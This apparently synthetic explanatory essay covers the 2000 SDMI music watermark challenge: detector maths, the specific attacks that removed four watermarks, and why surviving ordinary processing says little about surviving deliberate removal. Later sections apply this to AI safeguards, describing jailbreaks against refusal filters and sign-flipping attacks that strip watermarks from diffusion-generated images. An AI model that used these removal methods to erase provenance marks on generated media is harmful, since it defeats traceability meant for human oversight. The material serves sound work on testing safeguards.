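# What the broken music watermark challenges teach about adversarial testing of AI safeguards

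## What is a watermark, and what did the music industry want from one?

A digital watermark is a faint signal added to a recording, picture or video that software can detect but a listener or viewer does not notice. Advertisers use watermarks to check that radio stations aired their commercials, picture agencies use them to prove ownership, and record and film companies have tried to control copying with them. Developers of generative AI now put them into the sound and images their models produce. These uses work only if the mark is still in the file when someone looks for it. Whether it is depends on what has been done to the file, especially whether anyone has tried to remove the mark.

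In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music industry consortium, publicly invited anyone to try to remove four audio watermarks, and academic researchers reported removing all four within about three weeks. A robust audio watermark of that period had to survive the ordinary processing of a music file, such as compression, conversion and a little noise. Watermark designers have asked ever since how well survival under those conditions predicts resistance to a deliberate attack, and people who build safeguards for AI systems now face the same question.

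### How a detector finds a mark

To a computer, a recording is a long list of numbers, 44,100 per second on each channel of a compact disc. In the simplest textbook scheme, the embedder uses a secret key to generate an equally long, random-looking sequence *w* of +1s and −1s. It scales the sequence by a small strength α and adds it to the music *x*:

y = x + αw

The detector holds the same key and regenerates *w*. It multiplies each sample of the file by the matching +1 or −1 and averages the results over all *N* samples:

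s = (1/N) Σ yᵢwᵢ = α + (1/N) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The music is unrelated to *w*, so the pluses and minuses in the last term nearly cancel, and the score *s* is close to α for a marked file. For an unmarked file it is close to zero. The detector then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the file is marked. Many real schemes hide their signal in other ways, such as in faint echoes, but their detectors also compare a score with a threshold.

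Averaging does not remove the music completely. What remains has a typical size of σ/√N, where σ is the typical amplitude of the music and N is the number of samples. For ten seconds of sound (N = 441,000) with σ = 1,000, the remainder is about 1.5. If the mark has strength 10, a hundredth of the music's amplitude, marked clips score around 10 and unmarked ones around 0, both give or take 1.5.

The right threshold depends on the acceptable false-alarm rate, the share of unmarked files in which the detector reports a mark. Petitcolas points out in *Watermarking schemes evaluation* that some applications allow only one such error in 10⁸ or even 10¹² files. In the example, a rate of one in 10⁸ requires a threshold of roughly 8.5, and the detector then misses about 15% of marked clips that nobody has altered. A rate of one in 10¹² requires a threshold of about 10.6, which is higher than the average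 score of a marked clip, and the detector misses about two in three of these clips.

A stronger mark raises the score, but at some point people hear it. Averaging over forty seconds instead of ten halves the music's leftover contribution to the score and makes both kinds of error negligible here, but the file then carries a quarter as much hidden information per minute. Compression and other processing reduce the mark's contribution, so a mark that has to survive them must be stronger or averaged over a longer stretch. Inaudibility, survival and reliable detection therefore trade off against one another. Petitcolas describes the trade-off as one between perceptibility, capacity (how much information the mark carries) and reliability, which includes both robustness and false alarms, and choosing any two of these determines the third.

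False alarms are also hard to measure. Measuring a rate of one in 10⁸ directly takes hundreds of millions of unmarked clips. The alternative is to calculate the rate from a model of the scheme, but that requires knowing how the scheme works, which vendors often treated as a trade secret.

### How close is close enough?

For images, the usual measure of how much a change has altered the original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. With *x* the original, *y* the altered version and *N* the number of pixel values,

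MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The unit is the decibel, and a higher figure means a closer match. A typical error of 1% of the full range gives 40 dB, and an error of 10% gives 20 dB. Audio engineers more often use the plain signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the error with the strength of the recording itself (the mark in the example above sits at 40 dB).

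PSNR is easy to compute but takes no account of human perception. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can lower the PSNR steeply, because each pixel is now compared with a different one, yet nobody will notice the change. Petitcolas therefore puts PSNR at the bottom of his scale of assurance. At the top he puts a large panel of people who look or listen under strict conditions. The record industry called such people "golden ears".

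### Robust marks, fragile marks and the key

*Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001), a Princeton and Rice team's report on the SDMI challenge, divides audio watermarks into robust and fragile ones. A robust watermark should survive benign transformations, which are common changes that people make without trying to defeat the mark, such as converting between digital and analogue sound, compressing and decompressing the file, or adding a little noise. The same changes should destroy a fragile watermark, so that its absence shows that someone has processed the file.

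A claim that a watermark is robust is useful only if it specifies which changes the mark survives. In *StirMark Benchmark*, an early public test suite, Steinebach, Petitcolas and colleagues sorted audio processing into groups: changes in loudness, filters, room effects, format conversion, lossy compression, noise, modulation effects such as chorus, and changes of tempo or pitch. A separate group held changes with no use in normal production, such as deleting or swapping a few samples. They tested four watermarking schemes, three of them commercial, against a selection of these changes on six recordings. One commercial scheme survived many of the tests but lost every mark to resampling. Flipping the sign of each sample, which listeners cannot hear, also removed all its marks. The other two commercial schemes withstood resampling but lost every mark when the recording was shortened by 2%. Raising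 the pitch by a twentieth of a semitone removed the marks of all three commercial schemes, although listeners often thought the result sounded poor.

Steinebach and colleagues use "attack" for any manipulation that might damage a watermark, including equalisation at a radio station. So a vendor who said in 2000 that a watermark resisted attacks may have meant only that it survived equalisation and MP3 compression.

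Security also depends on what the attacker knows. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows the method, so that security rests on the key alone. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In the scheme above, a pirate may know that the embedder adds a sequence of +1s and −1s without knowing which sequence. There must also be too many keys for a pirate to try them all. Petitcolas, Steinebach and colleagues ask for at least 2⁶⁴ in *A public automated web-based evaluation service for watermarking schemes*.

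Copy control makes the principle hard to satisfy. A player that has to recognise the mark must contain the detector, and in a scheme like the one above the detector contains the key. Petitcolas describes how someone then takes one player apart, extracts the key and posts it on the internet, so that anyone can remove the mark. A scheme that let players check for a mark without holding the embedding key would avoid this, but he knew of no robust one.

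### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

The record industry set up SDMI in late 1998 in response to MP3, the compressed format that had made songs small enough to share over the internet. More than 200 organizations eventually joined, including record labels, electronics makers, software and security firms, internet providers and the societies that collect royalties for composers. Leonardo Chiariglione, an Italian engineer who also led the MPEG standards group, became SDMI's executive director. He recalls in *Opening Content Protection* (2003) that more than 300 people came to the first meeting, in Los Angeles in February 1999, and that four months later SDMI had a specification for portable players.

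That specification had to accommodate the billions of unprotected CDs already in circulation, which their owners expected to go on playing. SDMI had at first wanted compliant players to reject everything outside its own format, but by June it had dropped that demand. The Register's *SDMI drafts digital music plans* (1999) described a plan in which players would first meet basic compliance rules, then be upgraded to screen out pirated files once SDMI had settled on a technology. The restrictions would apply only to "new" music, so players needed a way to tell new music from old.

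A robust watermark was to do this job, which SDMI called Phase I screening. Labels would add the mark to new releases, and it would stay in the music through copying and compression. SDMI selected a mark from Aris Technologies, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that later became part of Verance. Phase II was to find out whether somebody had compressed a new song without permission, and for this Chiariglione describes a fragile watermark that MP3 compression would destroy. A compliant player would look for both:

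| Robust mark | Fragile mark | What the player infers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | not checked | old music | plays the file |
| present | present | new music, never compressed | plays the file |
| present | absent | new music that someone has compressed | refuses the file |

Suppose a customer buys a new CD and converts it to MP3 files. An old MP3 player doesn't check for watermarks, so it plays them. An SDMI player detects the robust mark but not the fragile one, so it won't play them. The labels could still sell compressed music as encrypted files under licence.

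An old recording carries neither mark, so a player that wrongly detected a robust mark in one would look for the fragile mark, fail to find it, and refuse to play music that its owner had every right to play. The table also shows two ways a pirate could get a song past the player. He can remove the robust mark so that the song passes for old music, or, as Craver and colleagues observe, he can leave the robust mark in place and repair the fragile one after compression has damaged it.

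### What the Call for Proposals asked for

SDMI issued its Call for Proposals for Phase II screening technology in February 2000. The Register (2000) reported that SDMI wanted draft proposals by 24 April and complete technical details by 18 June. According to Craver and colleagues, who cite the Call, the mark was meant to enforce a usage policy on audio that is compressed or has been compressed before. Under that policy, a marked clip may enter an SDMI device only if compression has not degraded it.

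The most specific account of what SDMI wanted a mark to survive comes from the audio magazine Stereophile. Its article *Watermarking* says SDMI's guidelines required a mark that listeners could not detect in high-resolution playback and that survived several generations of MP3 or analogue copying. The magazine thought these two demands conflicted, which is consistent with the arithmetic of thresholds. The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' world body, set out a fuller list of requirements for audio watermarks. The mark had to survive changes of tempo, added noise, MP3 compression, resampling, coarser rounding of the samples, and conversion to analogue and back. It also had to carry more than 20 bits per second and stay at least 20 dB below the music. SDMI's list may have been similar, but the federation's criteria are not evidence of what the Call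 contained.

It is harder to establish whether SDMI also required resistance to deliberate attack. Neither Craver and colleagues nor Chiariglione mentions such a requirement in the Call. In a press release quoted by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, SDMI said it chose the Aris mark for Phase I after "extensive testing for robustness and listening quality", but "robustness" could cover almost anything. Petitcolas defines levels of robustness that range from none, through marks that survive normal use by honest people, to marks that a determined opponent provably cannot disable. He cites SDMI's requirements as an example of the finite, precise criteria that suffice for the first levels, where the evaluator only has to work through a checklist. This suggests that the requirements were a list of benign transformations.

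SDMI did consider attackers. Its scheme was meant to stop people who would want to remove the mark, and in September 2000, with a handful of proposals left, SDMI asked hackers to attack them. Chiariglione defends the invitation as normal practice in the security field, where a new algorithm has to face challenges from peers. SDMI probably set detailed requirements for surviving ordinary processing and left deliberate removal to a late test by outsiders.

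Inaudibility caused at least as much trouble. According to TWICE, a consumer-electronics trade paper, IBM, Intel, Matsushita and Toshiba had tested the Phase I candidates, and SDMI claimed that its golden ears could not hear the winning mark. Later listening tests cast doubt on that technology, and an SDMI spokesperson told Stereophile, "We are starting all over again." In October 2000, about a dozen volunteers from the music and audio industries listened to three remaining Phase II candidates in a Nashville studio. One of them described in Stereophile's *Last night I saw him on the stair* how hard it is to listen for something without knowing what it sounds like. According to Chiariglione, none of the candidates met the golden-ears requirement, and SDMI suspended the work to wait for better technology.

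### Safeguards on AI systems

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to prevent misuse of an AI system or to make its output traceable. Watermarks on generated media are meant to make it traceable. For example, a speech generator can add an inaudible mark to every clip so that a detector can later identify the clip as synthetic. The engineering and the problem of testing it are both similar to SDMI's. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested such marks against common and adversarial changes, and described their robustness to either as understudied.

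Other safeguards stop a language model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers train the model to refuse requests for such help, and many also run filters, separate programs that read the request or the answer and block it if it looks dangerous. An attacker tries to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. Like a watermark detector, a filter usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold. A false alarm means someone with a legitimate question gets no answer.

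## How were the four music watermarks broken in three weeks?

Leonardo Chiariglione issued SDMI's invitation in an open letter on 6 September 2000, and the challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October. Talal Shamoon, an SDMI participant, recommended it to academics as a lab project for final-year and master's students, with a $10,000 prize. His message, forwarded to a mailing list in Farber's *A public challenge* (2000), said that SDMI would also hire experts to analyse the technologies. Some programmers did not want to take part. *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (BetaNews, 2000) reports that Don Marti, technical editor of *Linux Journal*, called for a boycott and objected to giving SDMI "free consulting services".

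### What entrants received

The challenge covered six technologies, labelled A to F. A, B, C and F were watermarks. D and E were meant to stop people from compiling their own CDs. For each watermark, SDMI supplied three two-minute clips at CD quality:

- a song without a watermark
- the same song with the watermark
- a second song with the watermark

Entrants had to alter the second song so that it sounded the same but no longer contained a detectable mark. SDMI did not explain how any of the watermarks worked, and it released no software for adding or detecting them. It ran an online "oracle" for each technology. Entrants submitted a file and received the result by e-mail. A positive result meant that the detector had found no mark and that the sound was still good enough. Craver (2000) reports in *SDMI announcement* that the standard for sound was MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second,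 about 1/22 of a CD's data rate, but his team did not know how the oracle measured quality.

Entrants who passed the oracle could go on to a second round. Salon (2000) reported that they then received a single marked file, with no unmarked version and no oracle, and had one chance to remove the mark. To collect a prize, they also had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team of nine from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They entered the first round and skipped the second, giving up the prize so that they could publish.

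### Technology A

Engineers can describe any short stretch of sound as a sum of pure tones, each with a strength and a phase (its position in its cycle). A standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), computes this description from the sound's samples, and its inverse turns the description back into sound.

Craver and colleagues began by subtracting the unmarked song from the marked one, sample by sample. In the simple additive scheme described earlier, the difference would be the watermark. With technology A, a slow drift in the phases masked everything else. Undoing the drift alone did not pass the oracle's test, which was one reason the team thought the drift was a separate processing step.

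They then compared the two versions by division. Let X be the FFT of a short frame of the unmarked song, Y that of the same frame of the marked song, and Z that of the corresponding frame of the second song. For each frequency f they computed

H(f) = Y(f) / X(f)

R(f) = Z(f) / H(f)

H describes how the embedder changed the strength and phase of each tone in the first song. R is the second song with the same change reversed. The team turned R back into sound, frame by frame, and the oracle accepted the result. This can work on a song whose original the attacker has never seen, as long as the embedder makes much the same changes at the same point in different songs. The team needed to know very little about the watermark to carry out the attack, and learned very little about it in the process.

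To find out what they had removed, they plotted H for frames a fiftieth of a second long, or 882 samples. Between about 8 and 16 kHz the strength rose and fell in regular ripples, which is a sign of echoes. Suppose the embedder adds a faint copy of the music, with strength g and a delay of d seconds:

y(t) = x(t) + g·x(t − d)

At some frequencies the copy reinforces the music, and at others it partly cancels it. For small g,

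|H(f)| ≈ 1 + g·cos(2πfd)

so the peaks lie 1/d hertz apart. An echo after one millisecond, for example, produces a peak every 1,000 Hz. Technology A produced two such ripples at once, and they changed rapidly from frame to frame. The team suspected a pair of echoes whose delays kept changing.

That was specific enough for a patent search, which turned up US patent 5,940,135. It belonged to Aris, the company whose watermark SDMI had already chosen for Phase I. One of the variants listed in the patent appeared to be the same scheme. The patent added little technical detail, but it suggested that the delays jumped between fixed values instead of drifting, so the team could look for how long each delay stayed constant. In the first second of music, they found six delay values between 0.5 and 1.75 milliseconds. The sequence seemed to repeat every 16 frames, or about three times a second.

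A detector needs this kind of repetition to find the mark in an excerpt that starts at an arbitrary point. The repetition also helps an attacker who lacks the original song. A faint echo is hard to pick out in a fiftieth of a second of music, but frames 16 apart share the same delays, so the attacker can combine them. When the team combined four such frames, an echo with a delay of 33 samples (about 0.75 milliseconds) stood out clearly.

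The sequence of delays appeared to be the secret key. The embedder added some echoes and subtracted others, and the pattern of signs did not repeat, so it probably carried at least part of the hidden message. The team never worked out what the message meant. MP3 and similar formats often discard much of the sound between 8 and 16 kHz, so that band is a strange place for a robust mark. The echoes there may have been the fragile mark, and the robust one may have been at lower frequencies, where the team also saw some activity.

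### Technologies B, C and F

The attacks on the other three watermarks were simpler. For technology B, the team compared the FFTs of matching frames and found that the marked song had notches, narrow frequency bands where some of the sound was missing. The notches were near 2,800 Hz in some segments and near 3,500 Hz in others. The second marked song had similar notches. The team filled them with random values of limited size, and the oracle accepted the result. A variant with different settings for the notches also worked.

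For technology C, simply subtracting one version from the other revealed short bursts of sound around 1,350 Hz, so the detector presumably checked for a signal there. Two attacks passed the oracle's test. One shifted the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter tone, half the distance between neighbouring piano keys, which moves a tone at 1,350 Hz by about 40 Hz. The other filtered out a band around 1,350 Hz.

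For technology F, the team changed the timing of the music. In their first successful attack, the shift in samples at time *t*, in seconds, was

6.75 · (1 − cos(0.602πt))²

The shift grows from zero to 27 samples, or about 0.6 milliseconds, and shrinks back to zero every 3.32 seconds. The program dropped single samples while the shift grew and repeated single samples while it shrank. Even at its fastest, the shift changes the music's speed by less than 0.08% and its pitch by little more than a hundredth of a semitone. Variants with other settings and other delay functions also worked.

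Craver and colleagues do not explain how technology F hid its mark or why the warping defeated it, but the simple additive scheme suggests a possible reason. That scheme's detector must line up its sequence of +1s and −1s with the samples of the file. If the music shifts by a single sample, each +1 or −1 multiplies the wrong sample, and the score falls to about zero. A detector can try many alignments, but the warping keeps changing the correct one.

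The attacks on B, C and F are fixed procedures. Someone who knows where B puts its notches can fill them in any song without having the original. The matched pair of clips helped the team discover the procedures for B and C, but a program could apply them without such a pair. The division attack on A is less general because it assumes that the embedder treats different songs alike.

### The broken oracle and the missing music

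SDMI said technology D required the CD itself to be present when someone copied a song from it. Each disc carried an extra 53 milliseconds of very quiet sound, called the authenticator. This was derived from the disc's table of contents, which lists each track's starting point and length. A home-made compilation would have a different table of contents and so need a different authenticator. SDMI gave entrants 100 matching pairs of tables and authenticators, then asked them to produce the authenticator for a table containing a track length that appeared in none of the pairs.

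The oracle for technology D never worked. Entrants could check it by submitting one of SDMI's own pairs, which should have returned "admit". The team tried several pairs, browsers and operating systems, and always got "invalid". They reported the fault during the challenge, but SDMI did not repair it.

They analysed the authenticators anyway. Each one carried 80 bits between 16 and 20 kHz, where people hear poorly, but these were the same 16 bits written five times in different orders. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 combinations. At 9 kilobytes per authenticator, all of them would fit on a single CD, and an attacker with a working player could try each one.

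The real number of possible authenticators may have been even smaller. Among the 100 samples, the team found two pairs of discs with identical bits. If all 16 bits were random, the chance of at least two such matches would be about 0.25%. If there were only about 2,900 equally likely authenticators, the chance would be about 50%. Alternatively, SDMI may have chosen the matching discs on purpose, to see whether entrants noticed. Without a working oracle, the team could not tell which explanation was right, and they described their analysis of D as incomplete.

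Technology E was designed to fix a weakness in D, which checked the lengths of the tracks but not the music on them. A pirate could copy the table of contents and authenticator from one disc and use them on a disc of other songs with similar track lengths. E therefore used the audio as part of the check, but SDMI supplied no audio. Entrants received the tables of contents of 1,000 CDs and a simple language for describing compilations made from those CDs, and the oracle reported whether a player would reject the resulting disc. Felten's team could have sent hundreds or thousands of queries and studied the answers statistically, but they considered the challenge fundamentally flawed and did not attack E.

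### How realistic was the test?

A pirate would have known more than the entrants did, because anyone who bought an SDMI player would have owned a detector and could have tested an altered file by trying to play it, even without taking the player apart. The contest's oracle took six to eight hours to answer, according to eWeek's *Sound Hack?* (2001), so an entrant who waited for each reply before trying again could make at most about 90 attempts in the 23 days.

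The replies were also vague. The team complained in a list of questions and answers, which Horns (2000) reposted in *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, that a negative reply did not show whether the mark had survived or the sound quality had dropped too much. Other entrants may have learned more. The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run* cites inside sources who described automatic rejections that included a number, which probably showed how much of the mark was gone.

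SDMI's terms allowed entrants to use the clips only during the challenge, a deadline pirates would not have had. Craver and colleagues say the time limit left some of their results unfinished. In *Analysis of attacks on SDMI audio watermarks* (2001), four members of the team, including Wu and Craver, criticised the "unrealistic expectations" of the set-up.

The matched pair of clips did help entrants. A pirate would have needed marked and unmarked versions of the same recording to make the same comparison, but could probably have bought both once a label reissued an old album with the watermark.

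The oracles also prevented anyone from testing whether a pirate could repair the fragile mark after compression, because they accepted only files with no detectable mark. A watermark that survived the challenge could still have been useless against such a repair.

Matt Oppenheim, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America and a member of the contest committee, defended the challenge to eWeek as a legitimate security test. He said the vendors were unwilling to disclose many details without a confidentiality agreement, and that he had offered Felten full access if he would sign one. That explains why SDMI gave entrants so little information, but it does not make the test more realistic, because the vendors could not have kept their methods from everyone who bought a player.

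### Did the altered music sound good enough?

Soon after the challenge closed, Salon reported that entrants had defeated all the technologies, citing SDMI insiders. SDMI replied that it could not draw a conclusion until it finished its evaluation. In the statement that BetaNews quoted, SDMI set three conditions for success: the technology no longer had its intended effect, SDMI could replicate the result, and the music had not fallen below a pre-set quality threshold.

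The oracle's automatic check was therefore only the first stage. SDMI's expert listeners, the "golden ears", then judged the sound. The Register's *SDMI hack* (2000) quoted one of Salon's sources as saying that successful attacks on all four watermarks had already passed preliminary listening tests, in which each altered clip had to sound better than a 64-kilobit MP3. Chiariglione answered that nobody could have completed the necessary checks for damage to the music in the time available, an objection that left open whether the watermarks were gone.

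Felten's team announced on 23 October that they had defeated all four watermarks. Within two days the vendor Verance, which Aris had become part of, denied this, saying that none of the 153 attacks on its watermark had met all the criteria, as BetaNews' *Security Firm Claims Win Over Hackers In SDMI Challenge* reported. Verance had a lot at stake because, according to Stereophile's *Claims and Counterclaims in SDMI Hack Challenge*, it had licensed its technology to all five of the largest record companies, and Warner was about to use it on DVD-Audio discs. An employee of one of the four competing vendors told The Register that his company had hoped someone would win the challenge, as long as its own system survived.

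The evidence on sound quality varies by watermark. It is best for technology C, where Craver and colleagues report that both of their attacks passed SDMI's golden-ear tests after the challenge. For technology F, they expected the altered music to sound at least about as good as music marked with technology A, because they had originally written the delay function to undo A's phase drift. For A and B, they had the oracle's positive replies but report no listening tests.

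Craver told Salon that, by the team's own measurements, the attacks did no more damage than the watermarks themselves. He also disputed the standard, because a change that would bother a recording engineer might not bother most people who downloaded MP3s, and piracy would work if they tolerated the result. This seems right for SDMI's purpose. People were already choosing compressed music over CDs, and they would have shared a file even if an audiophile objected to the sound. The listening panel was a sensible way to choose a watermark that audiophiles would accept, but it required attacks to sound better than a pirate would need.

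SDMI and the team also disagreed about repeatability. SDMI wanted to know whether an attack would work on other songs, which is a fair question, since a pirate's program would have to. The team objected that the second round did not answer it. The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and ‘inherently vulnerable’* (2000) reported that they considered the round an invalid test because participants had much less information than in the first. A finished program should not need the original of every song, but its author would normally test and adjust it on several songs, with a player to check the results. The second round allowed none of that.

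### The official count

The press published several versions of SDMI's result. BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000) reports the count Chiariglione gave on 8 November. Three of the six technologies had survived, and entrants had defeated two, although the judges could not reproduce one of those attacks on other music. The vendor of the sixth had withdrawn it, and SDMI did not report whether anyone had defeated it. Slashdot's *SDMI Officially Reports on SDMI Hack* (2000) gave nearly the same summary of SDMI's press release but counted only five technologies. The missing one was probably a watermark that, according to The Register, SDMI had already eliminated because listeners noticed it too easily.

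Salon, which Linux Today's *SDMI* excerpted, reported more details from the testing committee's report. For each of the three remaining watermarks, at least one altered file had passed the oracle. The attack on Verance's mark then failed the listening test by two votes to one. Attacks on the mark from Blue Spike, another vendor, failed the repeatability test because they did not work on one or two of the three songs tested. It is unclear whether Chiariglione counted Blue Spike's mark among his three survivors or as the one with the unrepeatable attack.

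Later in November, SDMI announced that it would pay $5,000 each to two challengers. According to LinuxSecurity's *Sound Innovation Society Awards Programmers $10,000 for IP Dilemma*, they were the only ones to succeed, and both had disabled the same one of five technologies. In January 2001, eWeek gave the official result as one technology broken out of six. Chiariglione later recalled that hackers had broken two out of five.

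The number of attackers is uncertain too. Most accounts mention 447 submissions, while Linux Today's excerpt has Chiariglione thanking 447 participants. "Submissions" is more plausible because Verance reported 153 attacks on its own watermark, and Felten's team alone sent in several variants against some of the technologies. Probably well under 447 people took part.

All these results are about which entries qualified for the prize. Felten's team had declined the second round and told Chiariglione, in a reply quoted by BetaNews, that they understood SDMI no longer considered them entrants. Their attacks could therefore succeed without changing the official score, so the score is poor evidence about whether a pirate could have removed the marks.

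The two sides agreed more than their announcements suggested. The testing committee's report, as Salon described it, acknowledged that altered files had passed the oracle for all three watermarks still under consideration. Felten's team received a positive reply for the fourth. SDMI's detectors had therefore missed each of the four marks in at least one altered file. The two sides still disputed how good some of those files sounded and how many other songs the same methods would work on.

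Other researchers also reported success. eWeek mentioned several groups that claimed to have defeated all four watermarks, including a French group that published its results online. Julien Stern, a member of that group, co-wrote a detailed analysis of one watermark and how to defeat it. He then wrote *Lessons learned from SDMI* (Craver and Stern, 2001) with a member of the Princeton team, drawing lessons for the design of copy protection. Because a second team also published, the results are harder to attribute to one group's luck or unusual skill.

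### The end of SDMI

SDMI never chose a Phase II technology. Chiariglione left at the start of 2001, and in mid-May the members met in Amsterdam and suspended their deliberations. TWICE quoted their statement that there was "no consensus for adoption of any combination of the proposed technologies". Paul Jessop, SDMI's spokesman, said a decision required near-unanimity and no combination met everyone's needs. The group planned to meet again in September to discuss its future. Jessop insisted that nobody was talking about dissolving it, since manufacturers were using the existing specification for portable players.

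It is hard to say how much the challenge contributed to this. Jessop did not mention it in explaining the deadlock, and Chiariglione blamed the golden-ears requirement. One member told TWICE that support had eroded because technology companies had developed their own copy-control systems and record companies had adopted different ones for their download services. Still, the attacks can hardly have made it easier for some 200 organizations to agree on a watermark.

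Felten's team presented their full paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2001, after a legal dispute over whether they could publish it. By then SDMI had suspended its search for a technology to replace the ones the team had attacked.

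## Why does surviving ordinary processing say so little about surviving an attacker?

In its 1997 request for proposals, the record companies' world federation asked for a mark that would survive ordinary processing, and added that there should be no other way to remove it without making the recording unusable (quoted in Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, 1998). An engineer can test a mark against a list of ordinary processing, but no list of tests can show that a mark meets the second requirement, because it covers every change that anyone might think of.

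### Average failure and worst-case failure

Let y be a marked file and D(y) the detector's decision, 1 if it finds the mark and 0 if it does not. Let P be a distribution of benign transformations, weighted by how often they happen in ordinary use, and T a random draw from P. The average failure rate is

F_avg = Pr[ D(T(y)) = 0 ]

An attacker chooses the change instead of drawing it at random, and only has to make sure that the result is still worth having. Let d(y, y′) measure how far an altered file y′ has moved from y, and let B be the quality budget, the largest change the attacker will accept. The worst-case failure rate is

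F_worst = Pr[ D(y′) = 0 for at least one y′ with d(y, y′) ≤ B ]

Both probabilities are taken over marked files and keys, and F_avg is also taken over T. If every transformation in P stays within the budget, F_avg cannot exceed F_worst, because the attacker could always use whichever benign transformation removes the mark. But F_worst can be 1 however small F_avg is. F_avg weights each failure by how often ordinary use produces it, whereas F_worst counts a file as a failure if even one transformation within the budget removes the mark. For example, if ordinary processing removes the mark from one file in a trillion, F_avg is 10⁻¹², but F_worst can still be 1.

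More random trials improve the estimate of the average failure rate but show almost nothing about the worst case. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the average rate is below about 0.1%. However, F_worst counts a change that defeats the watermark even if nobody could find it, so the danger from that change depends on what the attacker knows.

Definitions of robustness often fail to separate surviving ordinary processing from surviving an attacker. *Digital Watermarking Security* describes robustness as the likelihood that a detector can still find the mark after a noisy channel, and counts malicious tampering as a kind of noise. But that likelihood depends on a probability distribution over possible changes, and an attacker does not pick changes at random.

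### A mark on 10,000 numbers

The simple additive scheme shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the embedder adds wᵢ = +1 or −1 to each of n = 10,000 coefficients, which could be sound samples or pixel values. The detector averages the products as before and reports a mark if the score is above 0.5. If we ignore the contribution of the music or picture itself, an untouched marked file scores 1.

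Now add random noise eᵢ with a standard deviation of 10, ten times the amplitude of the mark. The score changes by

(1/n) Σ eᵢwᵢ

which has a typical size of 10/√10,000 = 0.1. To lose the mark, the score would have to fall by 0.5, five times the typical change, which happens about once in 3.5 million attempts. On this test the mark looks extremely robust.

An attacker who knows *w* can subtract 0.6*w* instead. The score falls to 0.4, and the mark is gone every time. The mean squared change, or power, is 0.36 per coefficient, about 278 times less than the 100 for the noise that failed. On the scale of 8-bit pixel values, the noise gives a PSNR of 28 dB, which is visibly grainy, while the subtraction gives about 53 dB, which nobody would notice.

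A change of amplitude *a* per coefficient lowers the score by *a* if it points exactly against the mark, which is the most any change of that amplitude can lower it. Random noise of the same amplitude moves the score by only about *a*/√n. To move the score as far, noise needs √n times the amplitude, or n times the power, which here means 100 times the amplitude and 10,000 times the power. Even then, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so it removes the mark at most half the time.

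The factor grows with n. Averaging over more coefficients is the standard way to make a mark survive noise, but it doesn't help against subtraction. With four times as many coefficients, noise has half the effect on the score, while subtracting 0.6*w* still lowers it by 0.6. A designer can therefore keep improving benign test results without making this attack harder.

### What the attacker has to know

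To use the full factor of √n, the attacker must know the sign of every wᵢ, which in this scheme amounts to knowing the key. Partial knowledge also helps. If the attacker guesses each sign correctly with probability p, subtracting *a* times the guessed sequence lowers the score by about (2p − 1)a. Random guessing (p = 0.5) does not lower the score on average. With 55% of the signs right, an amplitude of 6 lowers the score by 0.6, using only about a third of the power of the noise that failed.

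SDMI's entrants got such information from a matched pair of clips, but an attacker can also get it from marked files alone. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) measures a scheme's security by the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key. If an embedder adds the same sequence to many recordings, averaging them weakens the music but not the mark. With music of amplitude 1,000 and a mark of strength 10, as in the earlier example, averaging 100 recordings lets the attacker guess about 54% of the mark's signs correctly, and averaging 10,000 raises this to about 84%.

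Some attacks do not need the key. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from a list of random numbers, 16,384 of them in some versions, and turn it into a picture step by step. Some watermarks hide a code in the signs of these numbers. To check a picture, the detector works backwards to estimate the list, then reads the signs. With a suitable code, nobody without the key can tell a marked list from a random one.

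*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can still remove such a mark with little distortion. The attacker does not know what the signs mean, but does know that a number close to zero needs only a small push to change sign. Flipping the smallest numbers removed the mark with up to 15 times less distortion than white noise, which spreads random changes evenly over the whole list. The advantage is easy to check for normally distributed numbers, where flipping a tenth of the signs takes a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.32 with white noise and about 0.05 with targeted changes.

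Lee and colleagues defend against this by applying a secret rotation to the list, which hides from the attacker which signs are easy to flip. They prove that an attacker with realistic computing power who sees only marked images then does no better than by adding white noise. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) broke this defence by querying a detector, and replaced it with a scheme that transforms each image's list differently. It proves that even an attacker who has sent the detector a batch of queries beforehand does no better than by adding white noise of √2 times the amplitude.

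This is a big improvement on a factor of √n, and it shows that a designer can sometimes bring the worst case close to the average. But the proof measures changes by distance in the list of starting numbers. People judge the finished picture, and some edits they barely notice may move those numbers a long way.

### Losing alignment

A shift of a single place reduces this kind of detector's score to about zero, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key. Engineers call this attack desynchronisation. A quality limit stated in PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) may rule out such a shift even when no viewer would notice it.

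The time-warp attack on SDMI's technology F used a shift that kept changing. Petitcolas and colleagues had already described a cruder version, the jitter attack. They cut the sound into chunks of 500 samples, deleted or duplicated one sample at random in each, and rejoined the chunks. After filtering, the change was almost imperceptible, even in classical music. With a more careful method based on resampling, they could alter up to one sample in 50 of a voice recording without an audible effect.

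At 44,100 samples a second, the random deletions and duplications add up to a drift of about nine samples after one second. A detector could search for the right alignment separately in each chunk, but a chunk of 500 samples is too short to average out the music. In the earlier example, the music would contribute about 45 to the score and the mark only 10.

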